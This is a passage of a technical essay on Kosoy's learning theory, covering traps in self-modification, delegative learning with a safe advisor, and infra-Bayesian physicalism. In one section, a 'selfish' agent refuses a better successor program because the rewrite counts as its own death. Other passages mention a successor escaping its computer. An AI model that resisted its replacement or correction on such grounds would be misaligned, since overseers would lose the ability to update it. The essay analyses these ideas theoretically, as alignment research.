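The next version requires the refinement to contain infinitely many new bits. For predicting an ordinary sequence, this is an interesting condition. In Kosoy's example, the n-th bit of a sequence depends only on the largest k for which 2ᵏ divides n, and no program can compute how it depends on k. If b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on are the bits for k = 0, 1, 2, …, the sequence begins

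b₀ b₁ b₀ b₂ b₀ b₁ b₀ b₃

Learning b₀ determines every odd-numbered position, and learning b₁ determines half of the rest. After ten such discoveries, only one position in 1,024 is still unknown. Although a finite machine can express each of these regularities, none can express all of them together.

For programs, this version is still too easy to satisfy. Infinitely many programs have the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0; otherwise, do something else", and they all output 0. An agent that can recognise this form needs only the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 to predict every one of them, so memorising that one fact can produce infinitely many new bits.

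In the third version, every true hypothesis H must have a true refinement that one cannot reach by conditioning H on finitely many observations. More precisely, no such conditioning may produce a hypothesis at least as specific as the refinement. Because H is a credal set, Kosoy allows two kinds of conditioning on an observation A:

1. keeping only the distributions in H that give A a probability of at least p, for some p above 0;
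2. if every distribution in H gives A a positive probability, applying Bayes' rule to each of them.

This excludes the example with 2 + 2 = 4. H can include the rule that all programs of that form output 0 if 2 + 2 = 4. Conditioning on the single observation that 2 + 2 = 4, with p = 1, then gives all the new bits, so they no longer count as new structure. A refinement must contain a regularity that the agent could not have derived from its existing beliefs and a finite list of facts.

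What counts as new structure depends on the class of hypotheses. In the sequence above, b₁₀ is a new regularity for an agent that only has hypotheses about particular values of k. If the class also includes the general rule that positions with the same k have the same bit, the agent can infer all other occurrences of b₁₀ by conditioning after seeing it once, at position 1,024. A result for tree automata would therefore not immediately carry over to a richer class.

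Kosoy thinks it "very probable" that mathematics meets the third condition, but she has not proved it, and the conjecture still needs a precise definition of when a hypothesis is true. A proof would show that further structure exists, but this richness would not be enough to establish self-improvement, because the agent might not be able to find the structure with reasonable resources or use it to increase its reward. For example, if an agent's reward depends only on which of two arms it pulls, and it already knows the better arm, no discovery about programs will increase its reward.

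The conjecture would also have a consequence for Bayesian learners. A hypothesis that consists of a single distribution has no refinement except itself, which conditioning can trivially produce, so a true hypothesis of this kind would violate the third condition. Therefore, if mathematics is rich relative to some class, the only hypotheses in that class that can be true are incomplete ones, which do not assign a definite probability to every mathematical fact.

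## Irreversible changes and the limits of learning by trial

Recursive metalearning requires a regret bound, and an agent can usually satisfy one only if it can recover from its mistakes. Replacing its own program may be a mistake it can't recover from, because if the successor is faulty, the program that could have corrected the fault no longer runs. In 2018, Kosoy suggested treating any event that destroys the agent, including a change to its source code, as a move into a state it can never leave. The reward in that state is the expected utility of the world without the agent. Self-modification then has a value like any other action, but the agent can't learn this value from experience, because after entering the state it can no longer use what it has learned.

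### The successor as a trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls an action safe if it preserves the highest long-run value the agent can still obtain, in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Any other action leads into a trap. Suppose a faulty successor earns nothing for 100 rounds, after which a timer restores the old program. The agent loses 63 per cent of its total utility at γ = 0.99 but only 1 per cent at γ = 0.9999, so installing the successor doesn't lead into a trap. If the successor deletes the backup of the old program, the loss doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, so installing it leads into a trap.

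Now suppose an agent must decide in its first round whether to install a successor or keep its present program, and never gets another chance. In world X, installing brings a reward of 1 in every round and keeping brings 0, perhaps because the present program can't cope with a coming change of hardware. In world Y, the successor is faulty, so installing brings 0 and keeping brings 1. A policy that installs with probability p has an expected utility of p in X and 1 − p in Y. Since the best possible utility in each world is 1, its regret is

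1 − p in X

p in Y

The two regrets add up to 1, so every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. A longer horizon doesn't lower this bound, because γ doesn't appear in either expression.

The difficulty remains even if the agent can postpone the decision. Suppose the present program always earns 0.9 per round, while the successor earns 1 if it is good and 0 if it is faulty, and installing it is permanent. Let q be the average of γᵗ, where t is the round in which the agent installs the successor, counting 0 if it never does. The regret is then 0.1 × (1 − q) if the successor is good and 0.9 × q if it is faulty. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 0.09. Waiting helps only if the agent observes something in the meantime that distinguishes the two cases.

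Whether a choice involves a trap also depends on how one models the agent's uncertainty. If a fair coin inside a single environment decides between the outcomes of X and Y, every policy has an expected utility of 1/2. No policy could do better, so there is no regret and no trap. The agent's situation seems the same as before, but the uncertainty is now within one environment instead of between two hypotheses.

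Learning theorists usually either assume that the environment has no traps or divide time into episodes. In some episodic versions, the environment resets after each episode. In others, it doesn't reset, but each episode's regret is measured from the state the agent has already reached, so a trap counts against the agent only once. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to have low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. A self-modifying agent of this type would sooner or later install every successor available to it.

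### Intractable planning and undefined learning

Kosoy's research agenda separates two problems that traps create. One is that finding the Bayes-optimal policy becomes computationally intractable, even for a few deterministic environments with few states. Finding this policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

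Without traps, the agent can use Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and following the best policy for it. This can be disastrous when there are traps. Suppose the agent in the postponement example believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the successor is faulty. Installing the successor is worth 0.8 and keeping the old program is worth 0.9, so the agent should keep the old program. But under Thompson sampling, it has an 80 per cent chance of installing the successor at the first pick and a less than 1 per cent chance of still having its old program after three picks.

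To avoid this, the agent has to work out what each action might teach it and what it would do with that knowledge. With two actions and two possible observations per round, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 rounds. Kosoy has suggested looking for approximations, measured by how much of the gap between a baseline policy and the Bayes-optimal one they close. If the baseline is worth 0.9 and the Bayes-optimal policy 0.98, a policy worth 0.96 closes three quarters of the gap. It is an open question how well a feasible algorithm can do on this measure.

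The other problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. A class that contains both X and Y isn't learnable, so the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class doesn't apply to it, and agents can't be compared by their learning rates. On such a class, an agent that tests its successor carefully and one that installs it without testing both count as failures under the definition of learnability.

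In 2018 a critic told Kosoy that the obvious answer was to give up asymptotic optimality and maximise expected utility under a good prior. Kosoy doubted that this was computationally feasible for classes with traps. She also objected to what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent thinks that lifting its left arm may well send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and so never find out otherwise. The agent that gives a faulty successor a probability of 20 per cent likewise keeps its old program for ever, even if the successor is good. Kosoy wanted a theory that explains why intelligent agents do well in the actual world, not only on average over imagined ones. The critic replied that evolution tries many priors, so it is no coincidence if an evolved agent has a suitable one. That is a reasonable explanation for animals, but it doesn't help an agent choose between its present program and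 an untested successor.

### Why maximin is not enough

A worst-case rule guards against traps if the agent knows a safe option. Suppose the credal set in the postponement example includes both the hypothesis that the successor is good and the hypothesis that it is faulty. Installing the successor then guarantees 0 and keeping the current program guarantees 0.9, so a maximin agent keeps its program and avoids the trap, but it also never improves.

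If every option might be fatal, the rule does not favour any policy. Suppose we add a world Z, in which both installing and keeping bring a reward of 0 for ever, and put X, Y and Z in one credal set. Murphy chooses Z, so every policy, including one that installs any program it comes across, guarantees exactly 0 and has zero quasi-Bayesian regret. Making the three worlds separate hypotheses distinguishes them again, but it also brings back the regret of at least 1/2 in X or Y, because ordinary environments are a special case of incomplete hypotheses.

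*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* treats traps as a separate problem that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory solves, and notes that infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve it. An agent needs another source of knowledge about which actions are safe.

### An advisor who knows safe actions

In delegative reinforcement learning, that knowledge comes from an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts directly or delegates. When it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent observes the action and its result. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents the advisor as a way to avoid both paranoia and traps. It deals with an agent that must also learn the reward function, and makes quite a strong assumption about how well the advisor chooses. Kosoy weakened this assumption in 2017, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning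 with a Merely Sane Advisor*, for agents that can observe their rewards.

The 2019 paper calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it

1. takes only safe actions;
2. takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

Such an advisor need not be good at the task. In a bandit, where no single pull does lasting harm, even an advisor that picks arms at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to it would avoid traps, but its regret would not vanish.

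The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed interval. The agent takes an action itself if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

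As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, every action it takes directly is one the real advisor might have taken, so the action is safe. The number of delegations stays limited because each one tends to be informative. Suppose the agent wants to install a successor because hypothesis J implies that this is optimal, but hypothesis K implies that the advisor would never do it, so the agent delegates. If the advisor installs the successor, K is false. If the advisor does something else, this counts against J, under which the advisor would have installed the successor with probability above ε.

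Kosoy proves that, for γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is less than

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a fixed constant. The number of delegations grows on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is one in 100 million, the last factor in the regret bound is 0.01, and the corresponding factor for delegations is 100, over a horizon of about 100 million rounds.

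But the other factors are large. With 100 hypotheses, N⁶ alone contributes a factor of 1,000. Regret cannot exceed 1, so even if C is 1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds a trillion rounds. The theorem also covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ. It also assumes realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses must correctly describe both the environment and the advisor.

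The parent is a natural choice of advisor for a self-improving agent if it keeps running alongside its successor. The successor is more capable, so it may be able to model the parent accurately. It would then take only actions that the parent might have taken, but it could choose among them much more reliably. If the parent has a 10 per cent chance of finding the best action at each of ten steps, it gets the whole sequence right once in ten billion attempts, whereas a successor that has learned the best actions can do so every time. The successor still cannot carry out a plan that depends on an action the parent would never take, and such a case violates the second condition.

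The first condition may also fail once the successor starts changing the world. The critic of Kosoy's agenda gave the example of an agent that is building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy suggested having the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the agent would treat as part of the environment. A sensible advisor wouldn't continue with the reactor without reading an explanation, so an agent that imitates the advisor's safe behaviour would have to write one first. The same could apply to a proposal for a new successor. Kosoy hoped to turn this into a formal analysis, but the theorem doesn't include it.

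Kosoy has also outlined a method that needs no advisor and starts from actions known to be safe. Trying these actions may show that others are safe, and trying those may reveal still more. The agent would then be compared with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way. With a rich prior, the agent could establish safety only approximately, and she expects any guarantee of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks to be intractable.

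### A sequence of stronger algorithms

An advisor must get its knowledge from somewhere. Children learn about dangers from their parents, who learned from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole had no advisor. Kosoy's first hypothesis was that humanity happens to live in a favourable environment, where a small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap and large groups rarely try the same unusual policy at once.

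In the same discussion in 2018, she proposed a more general assumption. There is a sequence of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last, and the environment is such that

1. A₀ rarely falls into traps;
2. if A₀ runs for some time and A₁ then takes over with the knowledge A₀ has gathered, A₁ also rarely falls into traps;
3. the same holds for A₂ after A₁, and for every later algorithm.

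Kosoy's example of such a sequence of algorithms is evolution, then humanity, then individual people or small groups. The algorithms could also be stages in one agent's exploration, each of which makes a new "layer of reality" safe to explore. This describes recursive self-improvement through a chain of successors, assuming each learns enough to make the next one safe.

Keeping the risk small at each step isn't enough to make a long chain of handovers safe. If each handover has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a trap, the chance of at least one trap in 100 handovers is 63 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the chain is. The assumption would therefore need to specify how quickly the risks fall.

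The critic objected that most species have died out, and that people avoid nuclear war by thinking about it rather than by trial and error. Kosoy answered that her notion of learning includes such thinking. She said that people already know enough to avoid nuclear war without starting one to test their theories, and that she wanted to characterise the environments in which an agent consistently learns about a trap before reaching it. The critic found this research interesting but did not expect the real world to be such an environment.

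They also discussed which features of the world might justify the assumption. For example, physical effects tend to stay local and die out with distance. Kosoy summarised several such features in one condition, that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power" to it. This condition is a weak basis for recursive self-improvement, because each successor applies more of that power than its parent.

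The assumption may also be empty. For any learnable class, one can choose the algorithm that learns it as A₀, and A₀ then avoids traps by definition. Kosoy noted that the idea becomes more interesting if one restricts A₀, for instance by limiting its computation. She also conceded that assuming an agent will know enough to avoid each trap by the time it gets there may amount to no more than assuming that the prior is learnable. The proposal suggests an assumption but does not include a theorem. Any useful version would have to exclude at least one of the worlds X and Y, since the agent observes nothing that could prepare it for the choice between them.

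### Learning a safe description of one's own beliefs

Kosoy's sketch for metacognitive agents starts from a prior ζ over environments that may contain traps, and ζ doesn't have to be learnable. The agent must be able to compute efficiently, for any history h, what ζ predicts will happen next. A prior over a small set of environments with finitely many states would meet this requirement.

The agent treats these predictions as programs that it can run and form beliefs about. It looks for metahypotheses, which are simplified descriptions of what its own prior predicts. One example is a finite machine that reads the history and assigns a credal set to the next observation. A more useful metahypothesis also marks certain actions as safe and guarantees that they cause no long-term loss, without specifying what the agent will learn from them.

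A metalearning algorithm finds a good description by running simulated histories, where it can explore freely because a simulated trap does no harm. A "metacontrol" algorithm uses the description to act in the world, where it faces the usual tradeoff between exploration and reward. In the simplest version, all the metalearning happens before the agent acts. In a more realistic version, both algorithms run in parallel, and the metalearning applies to the agent's current posterior, meaning its beliefs given its observations so far.

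In the postponement example, the agent believes the successor has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. Suppose the agent can let the successor attempt one task at a time while the old program keeps control, and that a faulty successor has a 10 per cent chance of failing each task. A description of the agent's beliefs could mark these trials as safe. After 50 successes, the probability that the successor is faulty falls to about 0.13 per cent. Installing it is then worth about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for keeping the old program.

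Kosoy calls the resulting guarantees "opportunistic" because the agent can exploit a useful simplified description of its posterior whenever one exists. This addresses the computational problem because acting well under the description is easier than Bayes-optimal planning. It addresses the learnability problem because the agent has to learn only when it easily can, and need not have low regret in every environment. Kosoy thinks an efficient metalearning algorithm probably exists if the descriptions are small machines that satisfy suitable assumptions. But this is a sketch of a simplified model, and she has not stated or proved a regret bound for it.

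The guarantee is also empty if no useful description exists. If a faulty successor passes every trial and fails only after permanent installation, the agent can't use trials to distinguish it from a good one, and the original dilemma remains. Simulation can't help, because it reveals only what the agent's prior implies. If the prior gives almost no weight to the world in which the successor is faulty, the agent may regard installation as safe after any amount of metalearning.

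Finally, the approach depends on computation being free of traps. Kosoy considers it a reasonable approximation that running most programs has no irreversible harmful effects, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial. A successor may be an exception, because running one that is capable enough to escape from its computer is irreversible, even as a test.

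## Agents whose program is part of the world

Turing reinforcement learning assumes that nothing in the world can alter the agent's fixed core, but a successor on the same machine might. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) drops this assumption. Its hypotheses describe a universe that may or may not contain the agent, and the agent has to work out where in that universe its program runs.

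Part of the motive for making the agent's program part of the world is that an agent outside the world forms strange beliefs about it. The laws of physics don't refer to cameras, so such an agent needs "bridge rules" that translate physical states into its observations. Kosoy's example on AXRP is a towel thrown over the agent's camera. The hypothesis "physics changes when every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics plus bridge rules, so the agent takes it seriously. Without bridge rules, stating the same hypothesis would require describing the camera in terms of particles and fields, and a prior that favours simplicity would give it almost no weight. An agent outside the world also can't describe a time before it existed or after something else has taken its place.

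### Hypotheses about physics and programs

As with metalaws, a table y assigns an output to every program. A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a set of measures over pairs (y, x), where x is a state of the physical universe. A measure works like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. The physical states can differ between hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis may describe the universe as atoms and another as quantum fields. The agent minimises losses instead of maximising rewards, and Murphy picks the measure with the highest expected loss.

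The bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. It adds a third component, α, which is the set of tables that the physical universe doesn't distinguish from the correct one. If a program has the same output in every table in α, the universe runs that program. A measure over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
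2. Take any function s from tables to tables. Replace each y with s(y), delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The resulting measure over pairs must belong to Θ.

The second condition means that one can freely change the outputs of programs as long as the facts recorded in the physical world stay the same. This interpretation came later, and Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by the mathematical properties they prove for it.

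### One room, two programs

Suppose an agent wakes in a red room or a green room and then takes action 0 or 1. Let R be its code applied to "red" and G its code applied to "green". There are four possible tables of outputs, written with R's output first: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The physical state records the colour of the room and the action. The hypothesis is that the action is R's output in the red room and G's output in the green room. It leaves everything else open.

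If the state is "red, 1", the hypothesis allows the tables 10 and 11. The set α = {10, 11} passes the test, because swapping one table for the other still gives a pair that the hypothesis allows. If α also contained 00, it would fail, because a function s could then change the table to 00, and R would output 0 in a world that records a 1. R outputs 1 in both tables in α, so the universe runs R. G's output differs between the two tables, so the universe need not run G.

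Suppose the state records only the action 1, not the colour. The hypothesis then allows 01, 10 and 11, and α can contain all three. In that case neither program's output is fixed, but the universe still determines that at least one outputs 1. Kosoy and Appel call such cases partial realisation or entanglement.

Evidence about a program can also be noisy. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", a total of 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such cases the highest possible probability that the universe doesn't run the program equals this total overlap.

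The agent finds itself by looking for its own code. In the state "red, 1", the universe runs the agent's code on "red", so seeing red is a real experience of the agent. A longer history is real if the universe runs the code on every earlier part of it and the code's outputs match the recorded actions. When the agent evaluates a policy, it supposes that its code follows the policy only on real histories and only where its attached computer works correctly. Without the restriction to real histories, the agent would be responsible for copies with false memories, but an agent must trust its memory to learn. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls this definition tentative because only one minor result supports it so far.

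An agent can usually ignore hypotheses about universes where its code never runs, because its choice of policy makes no difference there. Hypotheses that explain the agent's existence therefore have more influence on what it does.

### Why a single distribution fails

The construction needs incomplete hypotheses. In the state "red, 1", suppose the agent replaces its open-ended belief about G with a single distribution that gives the tables 10 and 11 a probability of ½ each. Let w be the weight on α = {10, 11}, the case in which the universe doesn't run G. A function that sends every table to 10 moves all of w to table 10, where the distribution allows at most ½. The weight on α = {10} can therefore be at most ½ − w, and the same holds for α = {11}. The total is then at most

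w + (½ − w) + (½ − w) = 1 − w

So the total can reach 1 only if w is 0, and then the universe always runs G, even though the agent never saw a green room. Measures with a smaller total remain, which fits Kosoy's statement that with ordinary distributions "more or less, all programs are always running". In her view, asking whether the universe runs a program makes sense only if the agent leaves the program's result open, and for "2 + 2" the answer is always yes.

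The agent must be uncertain about its own behaviour for a similar reason. If it were certain of its policy, supposing that it follows a different one would leave no probability, which the theory would treat as Nirvana.

### The agent after a rewrite

Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent as one that cares only about its own experiences. The agent's loss is the loss assigned to its best real history, assuming the worst possible continuation if that history breaks off. In their terms, death means that the agent's code no longer affects the universe, which is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent. A rewrite could therefore count as the agent's destruction, as it did in Kosoy's treatment of traps. The consequences for rewriting below are inferences from these definitions.

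Suppose an agent has a lifespan of 100 rounds, its total loss is the average over the rounds, and its present program loses 0.1 per round. After ten rounds, it could install a new program that loses nothing. The old code's history would then end, and the other 90 rounds would count as a loss of 1 each:

(10 × 0.1 + 90 × 1)/100 = 0.91

Keeping the old program costs 0.1, so the agent refuses the improvement.

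A selfish agent can replace its program with one it knows to be equivalent and still count as the same agent. Suppose the new program outputs 1 after the rewrite. If the agent has already learned that the two programs always agree, only the table in which both output 1 fits the physical state. This settles the old program's output too, so by the definition the universe still runs the old program. Without that knowledge, the table in which the old program outputs 0 would also fit, and the old program's history would end. A single decision on which the programs might differ is enough to end it, so a selfish agent can replace its code to run faster but not to make better decisions.

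The agent's loss function need not refer to its own code. In general, it is defined on pairs (y, α), where y is the outputs of programs and α is the facts about them that the universe settles. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, where cells change by a fixed rule. The loss depends on which histories of the grid the universe computes, not on the agent's code. Such an agent can correctly value a successor with different code if it can predict how the successor will affect those computations.

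They point out that this kind of loss function doesn't depend on an agent's actions or observations, which should make it easier to transfer from a user to an AI system with different sensors. By the same reasoning, a parent could pass its loss function to a successor with a different body. But they have no regret bounds for physicalist agents, so the parent isn't guaranteed to learn what the successor does.

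Kosoy and Appel also define a score for an agent's code as the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from a baseline does at least as well as the agent's actual policy. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits. For selfish agents, the scores of a parent and its successor are not directly comparable, because the loss function changes with the code and the two scores would measure success at different tasks. The agent must also know its own source code, and extending the theory to agents that are unsure of theirs remains future work.

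### Copies as successors

An agent can also make a copy of itself and keep running. For a selfish physicalist agent, the best-off copy determines the loss, so an extra copy never increases it. Simulations count as copies. Kosoy and Appel prove that a selfish agent with an attached computer has the same loss as in the ordinary theory, but only if the programs on the computer are independent of the agent's own code. An agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation.

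In a separate forum post, Kosoy studied the copying of agents using what she calls anthropic Markov decision processes. In these, an action can lead to several new states instead of one, each with its own copy of the agent, and all the copies remember the same past. The agent aims to maximize the expected utility of a randomly chosen member of the population at a late time.

Suppose there are two states, s₀ and s₁, and three actions:

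- Action a duplicates a robot in s₀ and leaves a robot in s₁ alone.
- Action b duplicates a robot in s₁ and leaves a robot in s₀ alone.
- Action c moves a robot to s₀ or s₁ with equal probability.

If every robot alternates between c and a, half of them land in s₀ after c, and the number of robots there then doubles. Two thirds of the robots now remember landing in s₀. If they alternate between c and b instead, only one third do. The probability that a typical robot should assign to landing in s₀ therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards. Newcomb's problem also has this property, but no ordinary environment does.

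Kosoy's solution lets Murphy choose a time n and guess the robots' policy up to n. Murphy simulates the population under that policy and draws one robot at random, and the agent then lives through that robot's history. The agent goes to Nirvana if it contradicts the guess or survives past time n. If this hypothesis is learnable, the average robot will learn it, and the population's average utility will approach at least the value the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy expected this value to be the best possible average but had not verified it. She claimed the result should hold for any fixed way of weighting the copies, so the theory does not require deciding how to count minds.

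Maximizing the average reward over copies gives an agent an incentive to change which copies exist. If s₀ gives reward 1 and s₁ gives 0, choosing a after c raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3, although no robot's situation has improved. An agent with this aim would copy itself after successes and avoid creating badly off copies, whereas a selfish physicalist agent would not mind creating them. The model also assumes that all the robots follow the same policy, so it covers only successors that are exact copies.

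### Corrupted code and memory

The world can change an agent's program without the agent choosing it. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would never learn to avoid those rooms. It plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back in, each time intending to behave properly.

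In one remedy, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, the agent recalculates what it meant to do at every earlier step and treats any difference from what happened as a feature of the environment. Wyeth's newer design, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions together with its observations, and it plans only one step ahead. Wyeth argues that this agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, including the effects of later corruption, if the oracle can be used to compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and if the corruption always leaves each action at least some fixed positive probability. Under these conditions, a robot with this design could learn to stay out of the radioactive rooms. But if a fault always swaps two actions, the robot keeps choosing the one it wants and getting the other, while hardened AIXI can correct for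 the swap.

Predicting one's own actions can also lead to too little self-trust. In an example that Wyeth credits to Appel, an agent wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. An agent that thinks it is less than 50% likely to swim stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. If it planned all its actions in advance, it would jump, but then it could not take corruption into account.

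Wyeth stated a theorem that a self-reflective agent is nearly optimal if it gives almost all its weight to the true environment combined with its own policy. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts it is true as stated.

Kosoy and Appel's definition of a real history treats false memories differently. If a machine malfunctions and its memory records an action that its code would not have chosen, no later history is real. The agent takes no responsibility for what it does after the fault, and the definition does not specify how it should recover.

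### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. In the state "red, 1", both {10, 11} and the smaller set α = {10} pass the test, and with α = {10} the universe also runs G. Kosoy and Appel accept this limitation because a closer look at the world might reveal details that depend on further programs.

Combined with worst-case reasoning, this restricts the preferences an agent can have. Suppose an agent finds the red room painful and the green room pleasant, leaving aside what it does in them. Murphy can always add experiences to those the universe is known to run, so the agent has to use the highest loss Murphy can reach by adding them.

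| Experiences known to run | Loss the agent would assign | Loss after Murphy's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent would prefer not existing to being in the red room alone, but after Murphy's additions the two are equally bad. In general, the final loss can never rise when more programs are known to run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that destroying everything is the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse. An agent that obeys it could object to a faulty successor that displaced something good, but not to one that merely suffered in isolation.

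People seem to have preferences that violate the principle, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Matolcsi argued in 2023 that infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the principle and that this is a problem. The calculation above only partly supports the claim that infra-Bayesianism naturally leads there, because it relies on both the worst-case rule and a bridge transform that can't rule out further programs.

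Kosoy and Appel discuss several replies. They find it most plausible that only perfect physicalists must obey the principle, and that humans are not perfect physicalists. Another reply is that an agent can never be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death may reflect beliefs about what follows it. They also consider accepting the consequences. They argue that an AI system with a monotone version of its user's loss function would usually still act well, because it would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. When a reader asked how the theory could model people who can imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy answered that she didn't know. In a later review, she called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

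Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) changes the bridge transform instead. His "conservative" version starts from the measures under which the universe runs as few programs as possible. It then adds the alternatives needed to keep the agent uncertain of a program's output unless the universe runs that program. In the state "red, 1", it keeps {10, 11} and drops the smaller sets, so the agent can conclude that the universe doesn't run G. Ogren proves that the result is always a consistent hypothesis of this kind. An agent can then prefer that a program not run. It might also study a dangerous successor by reasoning roughly about its outputs, because only a detailed simulation would count as running it.

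However, a more detailed description of the universe may overturn such conclusions. Suppose the universe also contains a green room that the first description left out, in which a copy of the agent acts. The universe then does run G. The original transform had allowed for this, so the new detail only narrows the agent's uncertainty, but the conservative version had ruled it out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and rejected it for this reason. They expected it to impair the agent's ability to learn in some way, but did not prove this.
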